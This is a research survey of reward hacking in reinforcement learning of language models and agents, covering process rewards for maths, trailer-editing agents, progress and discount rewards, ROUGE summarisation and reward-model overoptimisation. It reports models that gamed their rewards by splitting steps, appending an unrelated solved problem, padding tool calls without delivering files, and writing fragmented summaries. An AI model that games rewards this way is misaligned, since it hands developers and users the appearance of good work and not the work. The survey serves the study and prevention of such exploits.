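The process reward models in ScalePRM write out a verdict instead of a number. The strongest version explains its reasoning about each step, labels the step correct or incorrect, and ends with a yes or no for the whole solution. Rahman and colleagues trained it without known answers. A larger model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote set each step's label. On 788 steps that the researchers also labelled, the majority label matched theirs 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check.

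They then compared several ways of turning these verdicts into rewards. One of them gave a solution

0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (1 for a final yes, 0 for a no).

Averaging removes the direct reward for length, but the solver can still raise the share of correct steps by splitting the correct ones. Suppose a solution has three steps, one of them wrong, and its final answer is wrong. It earns 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.27. If the solver splits the two correct steps into eleven smaller ones, the solution earns 0.4 × 11/12 = 0.37, even though the mathematics is the same and the answer is still wrong.

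A reward difference of 0.1 is small compared with the 0.6 for a correct solution, but the training method can magnify it. Rahman and colleagues generated 16 attempts per problem and standardised the rewards within each group. If 15 attempts earn 0.27 and one earns 0.37, the higher reward becomes about 3.9 after standardisation. A single correct solution among 15 equally rewarded failures would receive the same value. The solver may therefore learn only from the share of correct steps on problems it cannot yet answer.

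The solvers learned to split their solutions into more steps. Rahman and colleagues show two solutions to a problem that asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The solver took 19 steps after 80 updates and 39 after 270. Both solutions reached the right answer, 70, but the longer one spent its first three steps remarking that the problem and its notation need understanding, that one number is in base b, and that the other is too. This reward design led to the lowest test accuracy of those they compared.

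Another design gave each correct step 1/K and each incorrect one −1/K, where K is the number of steps in the solution. Solvers then did the opposite and packed their entire solution into one step. The rewards for a flawless solution add up to 1 regardless of its length, but the method also subtracts from each step's reward the mean over all steps of all attempts. Suppose one flawless attempt has a single step, which earns 1, and another has four steps, which earn 0.25 each. The mean over the five steps is 0.4. After subtraction, the single-step attempt has 0.6 and the four-step attempt has 4 × (−0.15) = −0.6.

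The merged step should have been harder to pass, because one error anywhere makes it wrong. However, the process reward model split the step into parts itself and usually marked the first part correct, which was enough for the solver to get a positive signal.

A third design used the step verdicts without averaging them. It kept the positive signal only for correct steps in successful solutions, and the negative signal only for incorrect steps in failed ones. Its accuracy on three benchmarks was 44.0%, the highest of the four designs, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. Without a penalty on the number of steps, however, solutions kept getting longer. The process reward model missed more errors in long solutions, so the filter had little to remove.

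Without safeguards, solvers also exploited a reward based only on the final verdict. They attempted the problem, failed, and then appended an unrelated problem that they could solve. One solver gave the wrong answer to a question about a walk and a coffee stop, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and received the full reward of 1. Accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward to a solution that contained more than one final answer or any text after it.

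### DeepSeek's verdict and the repaired rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned to reason largely through rewards for verifiable final answers. The report lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons: a step is hard to define in general reasoning, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a learned reward model inevitably leads to reward hacking, which makes retraining necessary. It adds that these failures don't mean the approach cannot work.

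The maths experiments support all three reasons. Solvers gained reward by moving the boundaries between steps, whether blank lines or explicit tags. Scorers gave filler positive marks and missed errors in long solutions. Process rewards kept rising while correct answers became rarer. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) found the same pattern in agents that act in several steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained from an untuned model with outcome rewards, solved 95.9% of MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the benchmark.

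However, repaired process rewards have sometimes done better than answer checking alone. Gao and colleagues gained at most about two points, and Cheng and colleagues gained one point without using any known answers. ScalePRM reports a larger margin. Its best model averaged 47.4% across six benchmarks, against 43.9% for a solver rewarded for matching the known answer. But although ScalePRM's judge checked solutions step by step, the model received only a single yes-or-no reward at the end of each solution, which counts here as an outcome reward. Since adding step scores to the verdict led to splitting, ScalePRM is better evidence for careful judges than for step rewards.

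In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used process rewards only to prepare a solver for ordinary training. They chose problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 64 attempts. Checking answers teaches little on such problems, since nearly every attempt earns 0. A copy of the same model acted as judge, comparing each attempt with a written solution that the solver never saw. The judge scored the attempt after each section, and each section after the first earned the change in score since the previous one. A section that brought no progress therefore earned nothing. The first section earned its own score minus the final score, so the amounts for an entire attempt always added up to zero. Attempts that ran past the length limit received no reward.

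After this preparation, Xiang and colleagues trained the solver on final answers alone. The table compares its accuracy on four sets of competition problems with that of two other solvers, one that had answer checking in both stages and one whose judge gave each whole attempt a single graded score.

| Reward in the first stage | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
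| Correct answer only | 56.0% | 58.8% | 42.9% | 35.3% |
| Graded score for the whole attempt | 59.1% | 61.7% | 49.1% | 37.9% |
| Change in score, section by section | 58.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 35.7% |

Both kinds of graded reward did better than answer checking on all four sets, but scoring each section did better than scoring the whole attempt on only one. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving credit for partial progress rather than from giving it step by step. Scoring each section also made solution length unstable. Solutions grew longer throughout the first stage until they began to hit the length limit, then shortened sharply. With the other rewards, their length stayed stable.

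Giving the judge the written solution answers part of DeepSeek's second objection. The judge's error rate on whole attempts at maths problems, averaged over correct and incorrect attempts, was about 18% with the right solution, 39% with no solution, and 50%, no better than guessing, with the solution to a different problem. Few open-ended tasks come with such solutions, and where a program can check the result, a judge adds less. Xiang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter solver on coding problems, which a computer can test by running the code. Graded scores for whole attempts raised its accuracy from 36.5% to 41.9%, while the plain pass-or-fail reward raised it to 55.0%.

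## Tool-using agents that keep working and never deliver

Padding is harder to tell from useful work in an agent that uses tools than in a maths solver. A maths solver's padding only adds text, but when an agent looks something up, opens a file or runs a program, the extra step might bring in something it needs. Such an agent usually also has to deliver something at the end, such as a file. Zhao and colleagues trained agents of this kind to edit trailers. Agents rewarded for individual steps throughout training took nearly twice as many steps as agents rewarded only for the result, and ran out of budget in 44% of their attempts.

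### Four editing jobs and two judges

Zhao and colleagues built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers. They trained on 43 of the films and tested on 81 tasks from the other six. Each type of task matches a stage in how a human editor makes a trailer. In Content Selection, the agent gets 21 to 36 candidate shots and picks the ones that belong in a short stretch of trailer. In Narrative Sequencing, it puts shuffled shots in order, and in Rough Cut, it decides where each shot starts and ends. In Fine Cut, the visuals are already fixed, and the agent chooses the dialogue, music and transitions and renders the finished video.

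In each attempt, the agent had up to 100 steps to inspect frames, measure sound, run commands and check its own files. When the attempt ended, a program collected the required files and ignored the agent's closing message. A missing or invalid file scored zero.

The outcome score, between 0 and 1, measured the finished work. For the first two tasks, a formula compared the agent's file with the released trailer. For Rough Cut and Fine Cut, Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the result against a list of criteria, and in Rough Cut a formula also contributed to the score. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the steps. It read each step with the tool's reply and voted +1, 0 or −1 three times, and the step score was the average. Two models from one company may make the same mistakes, so the tasks scored only by formula provide a more independent check.

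All the agents began as Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, and received 50 updates. Each agent made eight attempts at each task, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the eight. One agent learned from the outcome score alone. Another also received step scores, with a constant weight of 0.5. A third agent also received step scores, but their weight faded to zero partway through training.

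| | Before training | Outcome only | Step scores, constant weight | Step scores, fading weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All 81 tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Steps per attempt | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
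| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Attempts cut off | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

(The 0.46 follows from the other scores in its column.)

With a constant weight, the agent did worse than the outcome-only agent on every task except Fine Cut. On Content Selection it scored 0.482, which is lower than before training and about what a program would get by selecting every candidate shot (0.478). Missing files probably account for much of the drop.

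This agent would have looked careful to someone watching its steps. It received 143.6 images per attempt, compared with 84.2 for the outcome-only agent. It also wrote more reasoning at each step and more often used phrases such as "let me recheck". Late in training, it kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. Its outcome scores on the training tasks fell after update 30 and averaged 0.257 over the last ten updates, compared with 0.356 for the outcome-only agent.

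### Why relative scoring did not prevent it

Adding up step scores cannot be the whole explanation, because each score counted only relative to the same step in the other attempts. The training signal for step t was

outcome term + weight × (step score − average score at step t) / spread of scores at step t.

The outcome term is the attempt's own score, standardised the same way across the eight attempts. At any step number, the step terms of all the attempts add up to zero, so if every attempt earns +1 at step 60, none of them gains from it. The padded 40-step report, by contrast, gained a little from each extra step, however ordinary.

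The judge's scoring rules could also discourage delivery, though nobody has tested this on these agents. The judge gave +1 for new information relevant to the task, a verified correction, or an edit that clearly advanced the work. It gave 0 for routine file operations, and a valid output file alone earned no credit. Suppose that at step 30, six of the eight attempts look at another frame and score +1, while two write their file and score 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.46. After normalization and weighting, looking at another frame earns +0.27 and writing the file earns −0.81. The outcome term has to outweigh that difference for the agent to learn to deliver its work.

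The outcome term also weakens as the problem gets worse. If all eight attempts run out of steps without producing a valid file, they all score zero, so the outcome term doesn't distinguish between them.

The judge gave −1 for repetition only when the agent issued the same command and got the same text back three steps in a row, with evidence that the work was redundant. An agent that inspects a slightly different moment of the film each time never meets that condition.

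Zhao and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that rewarding inspection, reasoning and self-correction may help early on, when the agent does too little of them, but may later lead it to overuse them until its budget runs out. This fits the curves, but the experiment did not separate it from other causes.

### Fading the step reward

Zhao and colleagues then used the step scores only early in training. The weight on these scores stayed at 0.5 until update 20 and then followed 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³, where u is the update number. It was 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. From update 30 it was zero, and the agent learned from the outcome alone.

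This agent had the best overall score, 0.447, and only 6.2% of its attempts ran out of budget. It also kept some habits that the step scores had encouraged. It received 129.8 images per attempt, and it used phrases of self-correction in 36% of its steps, more than any other version. The step reward did harm when it continued, but it seems to have taught the agent something useful when the reward stopped in time.

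Most of the gain over the outcome-only agent came from Fine Cut. On the other three tasks, the two agents averaged 0.568 and 0.559, a difference too small to mean much. Fading also didn't restore the shorter runs. The agent still took 12 more steps per attempt than the outcome-only agent and ran out of budget on about twenty times as many attempts.

Zhao and colleagues chose updates 20 to 30 for the schedule after seeing where the constant-weight agent went wrong, and they started the fading run from that agent's state at update 20. Someone training on other tasks would have to find the turning point again, which requires an outcome score that the step judge doesn't influence. Zhao and colleagues also trained each version only once. The four evaluations of each test task show how much the results vary between attempts, but not between training runs.

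### The task where constant step rewards helped

On Fine Cut, even the agent trained with a constant weight on step rewards scored higher than the outcome-only agent, 0.239 to 0.201. The untrained agent already took 87 of its 100 steps on this task, so its runs had little room to get longer, and constant step rewards left the count at 85. On the other three tasks, they raised the count from 15–22 steps to 70–85. The step rewards were therefore harmful on the tasks where they lengthened the work most.

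Zhao and colleagues give what they call a partial and possible explanation of why step scores would be useful on Fine Cut. They had the step judge label every step of the untrained agent's test attempts. On Fine Cut it labelled 17% of the steps good and 36% bad, compared with 43% to 55% good and about 9% to 12% bad on the other tasks. An outcome reward gives every step of an attempt the same credit, so the agent learns little from it when an attempt mixes many bad steps with a few good ones. The labels came from the model that supplied the step rewards, so they aren't independent evidence that its rewards were sound.

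### Rewarding a subgoal once or at every step

The editing judge scored how good each step was. Another common design measures how much of the task the agent has completed so far, and the designer must choose whether to reward that total at every step or only when it changes. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested both options with agents that work through a series of images. In one task, the agent reads the text on each image and later has to say which image contained a given word. Earlier images disappear from view, so the agent must store notes and retrieve them.

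Each task consists of subgoals. After every step, a program checks which ones the agent has met with valid evidence, and progress is the share it has met. Suppose a subgoal is worth 0.2 of the task, and the agent meets it at step 4 of 20 and keeps it met. If the reward at each step is the current progress, the subgoal earns 0.2 on each of the 17 steps from 4 to 20, or 3.4 in total. If the reward is the change in progress, it earns 0.2 once.

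Rewarding total progress at every step gives the agent a reason to hold back its answer. Suppose a task has five equal subgoals, the last of which is the answer, and a limit of 20 steps. An agent that meets the first four immediately and never answers collects 20 × 0.8 = 16, while an agent that progresses steadily and answers correctly on the last step collects only 10.5. Rewarding only the change in progress gives them 0.8 and 1, so the agent that answers scores higher. Chen and colleagues prove that, with no errors by either agent, rewarding total progress favors the agent that never answers whenever the limit exceeds 1 / (1 − 2a) steps, where a is the answer's share of the task and is below one half. In this example a is 0.2, so a limit of two steps is enough.

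Prompt delivery lowers the agent's return, as it did with the report that earned a little for every step. If answering ends the attempt, an agent that has met four subgoals by step 10 earns 1 by answering at step 11 but 8 by running out of steps.

Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model under each rule, and once with only a penalty for errors and no reward for progress. The table shows the share of tasks in which the agent met every subgoal, including the answer.

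| Reward for progress | 500 test tasks | 200 further held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Progress so far, at every step | 22.6% | 12.0% |
| None | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 15.5% |

On the 500 tasks, rewarding the change in progress beat rewarding total progress by 3.2 points (95% interval 1.0 to 5.6), so it is fairly certain to be better. The evidence that it beats giving no progress reward is weaker, since the 2-point difference is only 10 tasks. The agent with no progress reward met more subgoals, 54.1% against 51.8%, but finished fewer tasks.

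Rewarding the total did much less harm than expected from the sums. One likely reason is that training compared each step only with steps at a similar stage of the same task. An agent holding 80% of the subgoals was therefore compared mostly with others holding about as many, which removed part of its advantage.

Rewarding the change in progress is a form of the potential-based shaping that stopped the bicycle from gaining reward by riding in circles. It also limits the effect of scoring errors. If the program wrongly counts a subgoal as met from step 4 onward, the agent gains an unearned 3.4 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. In general, an error of up to ε in measured progress can change the total reward by up to ε per step under the first rule, but by at most 2ε over the whole attempt under the second.

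Comparing steps with one another can itself reinforce bad steps. Suppose two steps are errors, with rewards of −0.1 and −0.3. Their average is −0.2, so the milder error counts as above average and training makes it more likely. Chen and colleagues adjusted their rule so that a step with a negative reward never gets a positive signal, even if the other steps scored worse. The editing agents had no such protection, and a pointless step that scored 0 could become more likely if the other attempts made errors at the same step number.

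### Crediting the step that passes a check

Some tasks come with tests that decide whether the finished work is acceptable. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) runs those tests after every step instead of only at the end. Its main experiments use AppWorld, a set of tasks that an agent completes by operating several applications. One task, which asks the agent to move a wake-up alarm earlier and turn off the other two alarms, has three tests. Each step earns a reward of half the change in the share of tests passed, and a correct result earns a further 1.

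An attempt that only reads the list of alarms and declares the task done earns 0. One that moves the alarm and turns off one of the others, but leaves the last one on, earns 0.33. A complete attempt earns 1.5. No failed attempt can earn more than 0.5, so partial work never outranks finished work. An agent that turns an alarm off, on and off again earns nothing extra.

Reading the list passes no check, so it earns no reward directly. But Ma and colleagues credit each step with all the reward still to come, so reading the list gets the same credit as the next step, moving the alarm. In a failed attempt, steps after the agent's last useful change get no credit. The editing agents' judge, by contrast, could give +1 for an inspection that never led to anything.

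Ma and colleagues trained models of three sizes, with three runs for each method. The table shows the average share of tasks completed on the first of two test sets. The method in the last row adds a discount.

| Reward | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 66.3% | 72.8% | 75.0% |
| Outcome plus final share of checks passed | 65.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Outcome plus changes, credited at the step | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
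| The same, with gamma 0.95 | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.1% |

Adding the final share of checks passed to the score of the whole attempt helped little or not at all. The improvement came from crediting progress to the steps that made it. This improvement was smaller for the largest model, where another method that used only outcomes reached 78.5%. Ma and colleagues think larger models fail completely less often, which leaves them less to learn from partial credit.

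Their method needs a task whose tests can run on half-finished work. This is often possible with a database or code, but usually not with a half-edited trailer. The method also needs the agent to pass the tests at different times, because if they all pass on the last step, every step gets the same credit again. Ma and colleagues warn that when the agent's own predictions supply the progress signal, the agent can learn to predict better without completing more tasks.

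### Averaging the judge's scores

Where no tests exist, a model has to judge progress, as in *SeekJudge*, the scheme for computer-operating agents. It adds twice the average step score to the attempt's overall score and gives every step the same credit. In one experiment with a presentation program, adding the average raised success on test tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. Repeated runs typically differ by about 2 percentage points, so a gain of about 5 points in one setting is encouraging but not conclusive.

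*SeekJudge* also reports a version in which each step's own score counted towards that step's credit. Across two models and three kinds of software, success changed by between −10.0 and +10.3 points. One model lost 3.4 points on average and the other was almost unchanged. This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, who improved results by crediting individual steps. The most obvious difference is the source of the scores. A check on an application's state is hard to pass without doing the work, while a model can score a single step too high or too low, and averaging over the attempt cancels some of those errors. The two methods also share credit between steps differently, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

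An average can still reward needless steps that score well, as it did when maths solvers split their correct steps. SeekJudge's overall score gives some protection against this because it accounts for how redundant the agent's path was and how much of the task it completed.

Developers can also use judgements about steps without turning them into rewards. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo, describes agents that operate apps on hundreds of real phones. When an attempt fails, the developers may have a stronger model or a person correct a single wrong step, or they may rewrite the request to match the part the agent completed. The agent then learns to imitate the repaired attempts in one stage of its training. Imitation has no return, so a longer attempt can't score higher in that stage, although the agent may copy needless steps from the examples.

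### Discounting as a charge on every step

Designers can discourage long attempts by discounting the outcome reward. *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) did this with an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web. Each step in a successful attempt earns the discount factor gamma raised to the number of steps remaining, and each step in a failed attempt earns 0. The agent trained with these rewards took 18.04 steps on average, about 6% fewer than the 19.13 taken by one trained without discounting. Its accuracy across six benchmarks was 49.1%, against 48.3%, so the shorter attempts did not visibly reduce accuracy.

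Ma and colleagues found a much larger loss. A gamma of 0.95 lowered the completion rate by 3 points for the smallest model, 10 for the middle one and more than 13 for the largest. They call this a length tax. If an agent inserts one more step, the rewards after it count 5% less toward the return of every earlier step, whether the extra step is an idle query or a check that catches a mistake.

Discounting favours short attempts even among equally successful ones. In the groups where every attempt succeeded, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit 92% to 94% of the time. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts without discounting (a gamma of 1), that figure fell to between 5% and 16%.

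The lost steps turned out to matter. This table shows the 9-billion-parameter model, with tasks grouped by how often an outcome-only agent completed them.

| Tasks | Steps, gamma 1 | Steps, gamma 0.95 | Success, gamma 1 | Success, gamma 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

On hard tasks, the discounted agent took 7 fewer steps and succeeded half as often. The smallest model's success rate fell less, by 5 points on medium tasks and 2 on hard ones, and its attempts also shortened less.

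Ma and colleagues also tried discounting only when all the attempts at a task succeeded, so that length served merely as a tie-breaker. The smallest model did as well as without discounting, but the other two still lost more than 4 points. An agent that learns to hurry on tasks it can do apparently hurries on the others too.

The two studies may have reached different results because the discount shortened the work by different amounts. The web-search agent took 6% fewer steps and lost no accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' study, the discounted agents' runs were shorter than those of agents trained only on outcomes, by 9% at the smallest size and 20% at the middle one, and accuracy fell more where runs were shortened more. The tasks and training methods also differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

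### When longer attempts are better

An agent that takes many steps isn't necessarily failing. Chen, Qiao and colleagues tested their web-search agent with increasing step limits on 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires long searches. Accuracy rose from 5.5% with a limit of 2 steps to 50.1% with a limit of 2,048, and most of the improvement came between limits of 16 and 128. (The paper's abstract gives 3.5% and 42.5% for the same range, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.) With the largest limit, the agent used 80 steps on average, so it usually stopped by itself. Its training rewarded correct answers but not individual steps.

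Training on outcomes alone lengthened the editing agents' runs on tasks they had rushed and shortened them on a task where they had taken too many steps. On Content Selection, Narrative Sequencing and Rough Cut, they went from between 15 and 22 steps to between 32 and 38, and their scores rose by at least 0.15. On Fine Cut they went from 87 steps to 65, and their score also rose. The agents in *ViStep-RL* improved while taking slightly fewer steps. After reinforcement learning, the version with 7 billion parameters averaged 15.00 steps instead of 15.76 and completed 60.0% of its tasks instead of 46.5%.

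An attempt can also be too short. Zhao and colleagues also trained the agent without rewards, teaching it to match the word choices of a copy of the untrained model that had seen a suggestion from Gemini 3.8 Flash for each step. The agent learned to write almost no reasoning and to stop after 11.8 steps on average. Its score fell from 0.284 to 0.044.

### Truncation as a warning sign

The share of attempts that run out of budget is a more useful measure than length alone, because it separates an agent that decides it is done after 80 steps from one that the limit stops at 100. The constant-weight editing agent averaged 82.4 steps, well below the limit, yet budgets cut off 44.1% of its attempts. The untrained agent scored much lower on most tasks but ran out of budget on only 1.5% of its attempts.

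A rising truncation rate is easy to detect because it requires neither a judge nor a correct answer. However, it misses some failures. The agent that stopped after 11.8 steps had the worst score of all but never ran out of budget. Some truncated attempts are also harmless, because an agent may have already written a good file and still been checking it when it reached the limit. The rate is most informative when it rises together with the step rewards.

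A designer who has a second measure of quality can check directly for a gap between reward and quality. *SeekJudge* scored every training attempt twice, once with the model that supplied the reward and once with the benchmark's own rules. When the SeekJudge model supplied the reward, the pass rate rose by 13.7 points on its own scoring and 9.5 points under the rules. When CUAJudge, another model-based judge, supplied the reward, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points on its scoring but only 5.1 points under the rules.

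## Summaries and chat answers that score higher and read worse

The trailer-editing agents earned a score at every step, but a model that writes a summary or a chat answer usually earns a single outcome reward for the finished text, so a longer answer doesn't collect more rewards. Longer or worse texts earn more only when the scorer rates them higher.

### Summaries rewarded for shared words

Early automatic scorers, such as the standard ROUGE family, compared a summary's words with those of a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two share, ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words they share, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed.

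In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a neural network to summarise news articles. One version learned by imitation, predicting the reference summaries word by word. A second was then trained further by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and a third combined both kinds of training. Five people rated each version's summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing which version had written them.

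| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the highest overlap was by far the least readable. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the imitation version, but ended in fragments such as "In 11 races. . The race."

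A short calculation suggests why adding fragments can raise the score. If a summary of length a and a reference of length b share m words, the combined score is 2m / (a + b). Adding a word that matches with probability p raises the expected score whenever p exceeds m / (a + b), which is half the current score. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, a word needs only about a 20% chance of matching, and common words such as "in" or "the" may often meet that threshold. So a reward can favor length even when it is given only once per summary. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

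The researchers addressed this by combining imitation with reward training. Imitation favours words that are likely to follow the preceding ones, which keeps the text close to ordinary prose. The combined version scored 1.3 points lower on ROUGE-1 than reward training alone and got the best ratings on both scales. Its lead over imitation alone is small for a sample of 100 articles, but the drop to 4.18 without imitation is too large to dismiss.

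Word overlap also becomes less informative as models improve. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that ROUGE, which measures word overlap, agreed with human judges about 57% of the time when comparing summaries from imitation-trained models. On summaries from their better models, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

### Learning a reward from people's choices

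Stiennon and colleagues replaced word overlap with a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two texts people will prefer. They showed paid judges two summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and collected about 65,000 such choices. The reward model gives each summary a score r, and the predicted probability that people prefer summary A to summary B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

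If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer A. The training loss has the same form as the one used for the process reward models that scored maths steps, but the labels are people's choices. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so the scale has no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted it so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

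They then trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write summaries with high scores. To keep it from drifting too far from the starting model, they subtracted a penalty for every token, proportional to the logarithm of the token's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. This logarithm, summed over each text and averaged across texts, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved. The penalty is the only part of the reward that adds up token by token, and on average extra tokens increase it.

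Used in moderation, the method worked well. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size.

To test the effect of more optimisation, Stiennon and colleagues trained several models against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different strength of KL penalty. With a strong penalty, which allowed little optimisation, people liked the summaries better than before. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted that people would like the summaries more and more, but people actually liked them less, and eventually the predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

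### Measuring where quality peaks

Tracing this curve in detail would take far more human judgements than researchers can usually collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

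They optimised with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL of this method is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9.

With d as the square root of KL, the average gold score followed these curves:

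- best-of-n: gold = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold = d × (α − β × log d)

The gold score starts at 0 for the untrained model. Roughly, α sets how quickly it rises and β how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches 0. The best-of-n formula was tested more strictly than most fitted curves, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose it from data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

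The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, which is at d = α / (2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Suppose α is 1 for best-of-n and 0.6 for reinforcement learning, and β is 0.25 for both. These values are invented to give the two methods peaks of similar height. Best-of-n then peaks at a gold score of 1.00 when d = 2 (a KL of 4), which takes about 147 answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning peaks at 1.01 when d = 4.06 (a KL of about 16).

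| d | KL | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 64 | out of reach | 0.64 |
| 11 | 121 | out of reach | 0.01 |

(At a KL of 64, best-of-n would need more than 10²⁸ answers per prompt.)

The proxy score keeps rising roughly in proportion to d instead of peaking, so a developer who sees only that score gets no warning. In this example, a model trained by reinforcement learning to a KL of about 121 would have lost everything it gained, even though its proxy score was the highest yet.

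The example also reflects the finding that reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing methods. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given KL and had the same effect as stopping training early.

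### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy explains part of the gap. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise that happened to raise the score. If the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in proxy score is a gain in gold score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove this and point out that such noise would never make the gold score fall.

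They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy learns to score longer answers higher without limit. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. They had seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

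Their results for a single riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", are more erratic than the average curve. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. The gold judge scored the pothole higher than the right answer, so it is not a perfect stand-in for people. The experiment measures how far the proxy drifts from the gold judge, which leaves out any further gap between the gold judge and what people want.

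Collecting new comparisons during training and retraining the reward model on them can push the peak further out. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimate from their formula that if the policy covers the distance d in k equal stretches, each with a fresh reward model, the gold score is β × d × log k higher than with a single reward model. In the example, one extra round of feedback at d = 8 would raise the gold score from 0.64 to 2.03. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it cannot hold for very large k.

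### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a developer can safely push with a given number of comparisons, M. In their simplified model, each possible answer has a quality drawn from a bell curve with spread σ, and the developer learns about quality only from the comparisons. They prove that the gain over the starting model cannot exceed

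σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the permitted KL and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The square root of a logarithm appears because the best of N random draws from a bell curve improves only that slowly as N grows.

Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the ceiling. More data raises it slowly. If every answer suits every prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 37%.

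Aouad and colleagues checked the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied M over the same range and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could deliver. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a curve in √M explained 80.3%. The experiment therefore supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. It only selected and reweighted existing answers, and it used no human judges.

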